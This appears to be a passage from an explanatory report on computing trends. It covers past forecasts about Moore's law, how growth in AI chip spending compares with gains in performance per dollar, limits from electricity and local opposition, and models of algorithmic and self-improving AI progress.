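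### Whether successors keep arriving

Kurzweil counted five computing technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips. Some forecasts based on only one of them did badly. In March 1949 a panel of experts in *Popular Mechanics* thought a computer that matched ENIAC might someday need only 1,500 vacuum tubes and 10 kilowatts. ENIAC had more than 17,000 tubes and used 174 kilowatts. Bell Labs had invented the transistor in 1947, but the panel considered only vacuum tubes. Intel's 4004 of 1971 could do much the same work as ENIAC on a few watts.

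The history supports Kurzweil, but four handovers are a small sample. The last one, from separate transistors to chips, kept the same kind of switch and changed how manufacturers made and connected it, so computers haven't adopted a new kind of switch since transistors replaced vacuum tubes in the 1950s and 1960s. The transistor also existed well before vacuum tubes reached their limits, so that earlier handover doesn't show that approaching a limit will produce a successor on time.

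In his 2006 reply to Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil accepted that a forecaster has to check that successor technologies are available and won't level off too soon. He proposed computing in three dimensions. Around 2001 he expected flat chips to reach their limits in 10 to 15 years. Memory makers now stack hundreds of layers, but stacked logic transistors are still prototypes and are also made of silicon. No device is yet ready to replace the silicon transistor in general use. Superconducting circuits need costly cooling, and nobody has made reversible circuits practical for large computers.

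In *Keynote Transcript*, a speech to chip engineers, Moore (2003) doubted that anything would broadly replace silicon technology, because it was the result of well over $100 billion of research and a rival would have to match it almost in one step. But he had also seen chips displace an established technology. When Intel began making memory chips, computers stored data in tiny magnetised rings called magnetic cores. Experts on magnetic memory invited him to their conferences and, he recalled, more or less laughed at the competition.

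Specialised silicon chips have recently improved price-performance more than any new kind of switch has. That counts as success on Kurzweil's measure, but progress has been slower than he forecast. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. An H100 then cost about $30,000 and performed about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so $1,000 bought about 3.3 × 10¹³, roughly one six-hundredth of the forecast. Gaming cards offered several times more for the money but still fell about a hundredfold short. If the price-performance of AI chips keeps doubling every 21 months, the H100 figure will reach Kurzweil's number about 16 years late.

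Moravec's forecast was much more accurate. He expected cheap machines to reach 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, in the 2020s. The H100 figure for 2023 was a factor of three short, or about three years of growth at the same pace. This comparison favors Moravec because an AI chip's arithmetic is less flexible than the instructions he had in mind. Still, he and Kurzweil had extended similar curves, and the main difference was Kurzweil's target, which was 200 times higher.

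### Predictions of the end

In January 2000 two researchers at Hewlett-Packard warned that the shrinking of transistors would meet fundamental physical barriers sometime after 2010. If the shrinking continued, they calculated, switching a transistor would take about 1,000 electrons in 2000, eight in 2010 and less than one in 2020. They concluded that the industry would have to develop quantum switches. They also projected that a factory might cost $30 billion to $50 billion by 2010.

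The forecast that transistors couldn't keep shrinking at the old pace was right. Gates in the latest chips are still 48 nanometres apart. But the number of transistors per chip kept rising without quantum switches, partly because manufacturers changed the transistor's shape and packed circuits more efficiently. Factory costs rose more slowly than forecast, and most new leading factories still cost less than $30 billion.

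In his 2003 speech, Moore listed limits he had once believed in. He had thought that manufacturers would never print lines narrower than about one micrometre, because that was already close to the wavelength of visible light. He later moved the limit to a quarter of a micrometre, but by 2003 factories were producing chips at 90 nanometres. Around the time he helped to found Intel, he also calculated that insulating layers thinner than about 100 nanometres would be too uneven to work, but by the time of the speech they were only a couple of nanometres thick.

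Moore's new forecasts were better. Kanellos (2003), in *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, reported that Moore expected transistor counts to keep doubling for at least ten more years, and they did. Moore also predicted that conventional transistors would keep shrinking for "ten, plus or minus two years", and suggested that a design like the FinFET might then take over. Intel began selling chips with such transistors in 2012. Moore suspected that supply voltages couldn't go much below one volt, and today's are about 0.7 volts.

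He was wrong about speed. Processor performance had grown by about 50% a year, and he saw no sign of a slowdown, although he warned that heat and leakage were becoming serious problems. Clock speeds stopped rising the following year.

The difference between transistor counts and clock speed also caused confusion in a 2005 debate. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), saw no noticeable slowdown in computer technology and wrote that a two-year doubling time for "chip speed, memory capacity and so on" implied a thousandfold increase in twenty years. A thousandfold rise in clock speed would have produced 3,800-gigahertz processors by September 2025, when the twenty years ended, but the fastest desktop chips had not doubled in speed. Record transistor counts came close to his forecast, since at their long-run pace they rise about 900-fold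 in twenty years.

Several readers of his post on Crooked Timber thought Moore's law had ended or soon would. One pointed out that Intel's fastest processor was only 26% faster than the one it had released two years earlier. Another joked that Kurzweil had published a book based on Moore's law in the year it stopped working. Both were right about clock speed but wrong about transistor counts. A third expected quantum mechanics to end Moore's law in 10 years, or 15 with "a few miracles". Transistor counts were still rising in 2020, though by then each new generation was harder and more expensive to make.

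The reader who had noticed Intel's slowdown also predicted transistors smaller than a silicon atom by about 2020, probably because of an arithmetic mistake. Under Moore's law, a transistor's area halves every two years, so its width shrinks only by a factor of 1.4. Starting from 90 nanometres in 2004, the width would be about 5.6 nanometres in 2020. Halving the width instead of the area gives about 0.35 nanometres, close to the size of an atom. A reader of the copy of the post on Quiggin's own blog gave the most accurate reply, that Moore's law concerns only transistor density and that chip speed had already slowed.

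### Why failed warnings are easy to find

People who expect Moore's law to continue often point out that others have wrongly predicted its end for decades. That record would look bad even if the end were close. Suppose a trend lasts 60 years, and every year somebody predicts it will end within ten. By year 55, all the predictions from the first 45 years have failed and none has yet succeeded, but those made since year 50 will come true.

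The failed predictions show that some of the limits people named were weaker than they looked. They also help explain why the end so often seemed about a decade away. Engineers usually know how to make the next few generations of chips but not the ones after that. In an industry view from 2004, Doering describes a roadmap that extended recent trends 15 years ahead and used colours to mark how risky each step looked. Each new edition extended further into the future. A gap in the plans ten years from now is therefore normal and is weak evidence that progress will stop.

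Forecasts that progress would continue have failed too, including those of 10-gigahertz processors and of Intel's 10-nanometre chips in 2017, but people repeat them less often than failed predictions of an end. Correct warnings are also easy to forget, because people can switch to a quantity that is still growing. They could switch to transistor counts when clock speeds stalled, and to AI performance per dollar when transistors stopped getting reliably cheaper. Scoring the forecasts fairly would require listing them all in advance and using the same quantity throughout, as hindcasts do.

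## Observation of AI computing: better chips or more spending

AI companies get much more computing power every year, even though transistors now shrink slowly and no longer reliably get cheaper. Designers find ways to do more arithmetic with each transistor, and buyers spend more. These two effects multiply:

growth in computing bought = growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar

A company that spends 1.7 times as much as last year on chips that do 1.5 times as much work per dollar gets about 2.5 times as much computing. Objections to Moore's law concern growth in performance per dollar. Growth in spending depends on available money, factories and electricity, and may reach its limits sooner.

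### How Epoch AI counts computing power

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips in the world from sales, because no public register lists them. For Nvidia, it divides the company's quarterly revenue among types of chip, using what managers tell investors, and then divides each share by the chip's estimated price. To add different chips together, Epoch AI converts them to H100s according to how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million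 H100s.

A price estimate that is always 10% too high makes every count too low but leaves the growth rate unchanged. Errors that change over time distort the growth rate, as would happen if large customers started getting bigger discounts. The figures also include chips that buyers haven't installed yet, and they use peak speeds that real programs rarely reach.

The growth rate depends on the starting date too. Epoch AI found that the world's total stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while the stock of Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The present pace is close to the 2.3-fold average, and 2023 looks like the exception.

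It isn't clear whether growth is still slowing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024 but say it isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July.

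According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65% and the average chip became about 21% more powerful, so most of the increase came from making more chips.

### How much of the growth is spending

Capital spending, which is what companies spend on long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers, gives a quick estimate. Tom's Hardware put the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion in 2025. The plans for 2026 that Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) add up to about $740 billion, 1.8 times as much. If spending on AI chips grew at the same rate, better hardware would account for the remaining factor of about 1.4 (2.5 divided by 1.8).

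Spending on chips can grow faster than total capital spending, which also covers land, power equipment and Amazon's warehouses. Kelly (2026), in *‘Now, compute is revenue’*, reported in August that Nvidia's data-centre revenue had risen by 117% in a year. If all spending on AI chips had grown that fast, better hardware would account for only a factor of 1.15 in the growth of AI computing.

The choice of companies has the opposite effect. These four and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their spending has therefore probably grown faster than everyone else's, and using worldwide spending would attribute more of the growth in computing to better hardware. Timing adds further error, because money spent late in one year often pays for chips that start running in the next.

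Epoch AI's direct estimate of performance per dollar avoids most of these problems. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined speed of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them. Adjusted for inflation, this ratio grew by a factor of 1.49 a year (90% confidence interval 1.36 to 1.66). Without the adjustment, the factor is 1.45, which is the fairer comparison with capital spending. The rough answer of 1.4 is close, but partly by luck, because it is for 2026 and the direct estimate covers 2023 to 2025.

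Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures, in 2025 dollars, splits the growth year by year.

| Change | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1 times ($39 billion to $120 billion) | 1.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6 times ($120 billion to $196 billion) | 1.9 times | 3.1 times |

Spending explains nearly all of the growth in 2024. In 2025, when Blackwell chips replaced the H100, better performance per dollar explains slightly more than half. One year's split is therefore a poor guide to the next. (The totals grow faster than 2.5-fold partly because they cover different dates and partly because this measure gives some credit for 4-bit arithmetic.)

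Performance per dollar also depends on who sells the chip. Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. If buyers moved from Nvidia's chips to ones they design themselves, average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip got faster.

The rate is the same over a longer period. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Performance per dollar rose 37-fold, or 49% a year over nine years, so the recent figure isn't just a product of the boom.

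### Gains that need no smaller transistors

The speed of a single Nvidia chip at AI work rose about a thousandfold in a decade, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100 of 2022. In a talk at the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributed the gain to four causes.

| Cause | Gain |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 times |
| Instructions that each do more arithmetic | 12.5 times |
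| Better manufacturing, from the 28-nanometre node to the 5-nanometre one | 2.5 times |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 times |

Neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding, so they can compute with shorter numbers. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² small products, so going from 32 binary digits to 8 cuts the work to one-sixteenth.

The larger instructions reduce the energy spent on overhead. In Dally's figures, fetching an instruction and its data took about 20 times as much energy as one 16-bit multiplication and addition. Nvidia therefore added circuits that multiply small matrices, or blocks of numbers. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a single instruction can start all of them, which cuts the overhead to about a fifth of the energy spent on arithmetic.

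A factor of 2.5 probably understates manufacturing's contribution. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 11 times as many as the K20X, and without them it would have had much less room for matrix circuits. Because smaller transistors make room for better designs, the contributions of the two are hard to separate.

The newest chips' gains depend even less on better manufacturing. The H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and the GB300 about 15 × 10¹⁵ on 4-bit ones. Of that 7.5-fold gain, a factor of two comes from using two pieces of silicon, a factor of three from 4-bit arithmetic, and only about 1.25 from making each piece faster at 8-bit arithmetic. Both chips use almost the same manufacturing process. The second piece of silicon adds to the price, so performance per dollar rises by much less than 7.5-fold.

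Faster memory helps too, because many AI systems spend more time moving numbers than multiplying them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights (the numbers it learned in training), on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips read the weights from memory again for each one. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576,000 gigabytes per second, so one reading takes 0.87 milliseconds.

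An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore needs about 870 milliseconds of reading the weights. The arithmetic for one user, including 8,000 tokens of input, takes about 1.5 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. When a rack serves many users together, they share each reading of the weights. In this idealised case, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only above about 870 users per rack.

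Long conversations make memory even scarcer, because the chips also have to store data about everything said so far. SemiAnalysis describes how operators move some of this data to slower memory when the fast memory beside the chip fills up. Fast links between chips also save memory. The 72 chips in the example can share one copy of the model only because they exchange data quickly enough to work as one machine.

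A count of operations per second does not capture these improvements, so Epoch AI built an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) uses this index to estimate how much work the world's chips could do running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power became about 1.8 times as useful for agents. The estimate covers only one year, in which a new generation of chips took over, so extrapolating from it would be rash.

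### Which of these gains run out

Gains from shorter numbers will run out first, because a number can't have fewer than one bit. From 4 bits, only two halvings remain. Together they would make chips four times faster if speed doubles with each halving, or 16 times faster if the gain follows Dally's square rule. The real gain may be smaller, since a one-bit weight can take only two values and a model may need many more weights to compensate.

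New number formats took three to four years to come into wide use, according to Epoch AI. Two more steps at that pace would take six to eight years. A fourfold gain spread over that period would add 19% to 26% a year and then stop.

Most of the 49% annual improvement in price-performance would continue even if chips stopped moving to shorter numbers. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works on, so a chip that halves the bits and doubles the speed gets the same score. The GB300 is a partial exception, because halving the bits tripled its speed.

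Matrix circuits have provided most of the efficiency gains they can. If overhead uses only a fifth as much energy as arithmetic, removing it would make the chip at most 1.2 times as efficient.

Software has more room to improve. Epoch AI fitted its model of Kimi's sister version, K2.5, to 111 real runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. Perfect software could therefore give a one-time speedup of about 1.5 times for work limited by arithmetic and about 3.3 times for work limited by memory.

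Makers can keep raising memory speed by adding more memory and connections, though these take up space and power. Supply is a more immediate problem. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that stacked memory and advanced packaging (which joins that memory to the processor), rather than the processors themselves, held back the production of AI chips in 2025.

If chip designs stopped improving and only imec's planned rise in transistor density remained, the performance of a given area of silicon would grow about 10% a year. Nothing suggests that this slowdown has begun, since performance per dollar rose more in 2025 than in any other year in Epoch AI's series. Estimates of silicon's physical limits also leave room for better designs, but a forecast of 49% annual growth through the 2030s depends on designs that nobody has described yet.

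### How long spending can keep growing

Growth in spending will run out sooner. The next table shows the four companies' spending if it is multiplied by 1.8 each year. It assumes that world output is about $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

| Year | Spending | World output | Spending as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | $120 trillion | 0.6% |
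| 2031 | $14 trillion | $153 trillion | 9% |
| 2036 | $264 trillion | $195 trillion | 135% |

Four companies can't spend more than the whole world produces, so this growth has to slow within ten years. The same conclusion holds at a lower growth rate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, which means it grew by a factor of a little over 1.6 a year. At a factor of 1.6, the four companies would spend $81 trillion in 2036, about 42% of world output. Countries now invest only about a quarter of their output in total, including housing, roads and factories.

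Financial limits come much earlier. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the capital spending of the four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, further growth depends on savings, lenders and investors. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year and expects that faster growth in computing power would require dramatic economic changes.

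If spending slowed to the growth rate of the economy while performance per dollar kept improving by 45% a year before adjusting for inflation, the amount of computing power bought would grow about 1.5-fold a year, doubling every 20 months. In ten years it would grow about 67-fold, compared with 9,500-fold at the present rate. Most of the growth in a long extrapolation of AI computing therefore comes from assuming that spending will keep growing at its present rate, an assumption unrelated to Moore's law.

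### Electricity, building time and local votes

Electricity use rises whenever computing grows faster than chips become more efficient. With computing growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improving by 40%, demand for power grows about 1.8-fold a year. The largest sites show the same pattern. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical power had doubled about every ten months. These rates imply that efficiency improved by about 43% a year.

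AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's electricity use. Starting from 30 gigawatts, growth of 1.8-fold a year would bring it to about 550 gigawatts in 2031. In about eight years, it would pass the world's present average electricity use of roughly 3,600 gigawatts. Power and money would thus run short at around the same time. A tenfold improvement in chip efficiency, on top of the present trend, would postpone the electricity problem by only about four years.

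Construction time limits the supply of data centres less than the supply of chips. Companies have built some of the largest AI sites in less than two years. New chip factories take three to five years, so decisions made now affect supply around 2030. TSMC announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year to expand, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*.

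Local opposition has also become a limit. In November 2026 American voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the reasons.

If a town refuses a data centre, the chips can still be sold because the owner can build elsewhere. Moving takes time, though, and American voters have unusual influence over the industry because, according to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. Opposition is more likely to raise costs and delay projects than to cap the amount of computing, unless many more places refuse data centres.

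### Whether better algorithms can replace better chips

Algorithms are the methods by which an AI system learns and produces answers. A better algorithm reaches the same result with less computing, so it has a similar effect to a faster chip. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of about three each year, and cites work that puts the factor at six for modern systems. It multiplies the factor of three by annual growth of 1.5-fold in hardware performance and 2.5-fold in spending. The result is 11-fold annual growth in "effective compute", which the report rounds down to ten.

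On these figures, progress would remain fast even if spending stopped growing. The cost of a fixed task would still fall at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. Observed prices have fallen faster, by five- to tenfold a year in one study the report cites and 13-fold in another. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises a finding that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology. Part of the fall comes from competition between sellers, who can't price below cost forever.

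Recent training runs also suggest that better methods can partly replace more computing. The largest run with a public estimate in 2025 was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Our World in Data gives about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra, released 14 months later. The size of the largest known run grew about 1.7-fold a year between the two, far below the long-run average of 4.3-fold, while models kept improving quickly. But about half of the notable models in the data have no estimate, including many of the newest, so a larger run may be missing. Companies may also be using more computing to run their models than to train them.

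There are good reasons to doubt that better algorithms could make up the whole difference. If spending stayed flat, algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year, instead of threefold, to keep effective computing growing 11-fold a year. Doing today's tasks with less computing is also different from gaining new abilities. The DeepMind report acknowledges that more advanced systems might need much more computing, and that rivals in fields such as cyber-defence might use up any savings by running more systems.

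Algorithms and hardware aren't fully independent either. Researchers find better training methods by trying them out, which takes computing power, and the threefold rate comes from a period when they had more of it every year. Nobody has observed how fast algorithms improve when computing power stops growing.

AI systems that do research could change this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University discusses a model in which computing power C stays fixed and efficiency A improves:

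dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here δ sets the overall pace. A more efficient AI can run more copies of itself as researchers. The exponent λ, which is at most one, measures how much extra researchers help when some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 19% less time than the one before, and with the values swapped, each takes 23% more.

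In this model, slower hardware doesn't prevent an acceleration. But the equation treats computing only as a way to run AI researchers and leaves out the computing their experiments need. Ord argues separately that each improvement takes time to pass through the cycle of research, training and use. The curve can't reach infinity at a finite date unless that time shrinks towards zero, though growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Training a large model now takes weeks or months, and that time is harder to shorten without faster hardware.

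Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements build on each other from cycle to cycle if the ratio of the first to the second is above one, and fade if it is below one. In the basic model, more computing speeds up progress but doesn't change the ratio. A hardware slowdown would therefore delay a self-amplifying process without necessarily ending it.

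Rising difficulty could end the process, however. In Burtsev's main scenario, difficulty grows as 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the way to the limit of the current approach. If the gain from better AI stays at 3, the ratio of gain to difficulty starts at 1.5, falls to 1 a third of the way to the limit and reaches 0.75 halfway. A new approach could move the limit and restart the process. Burtsev offers these numbers as illustrations, because existing tests of AI research measure how well systems perform particular tasks but not how much each improvement speeds up development of the next system.
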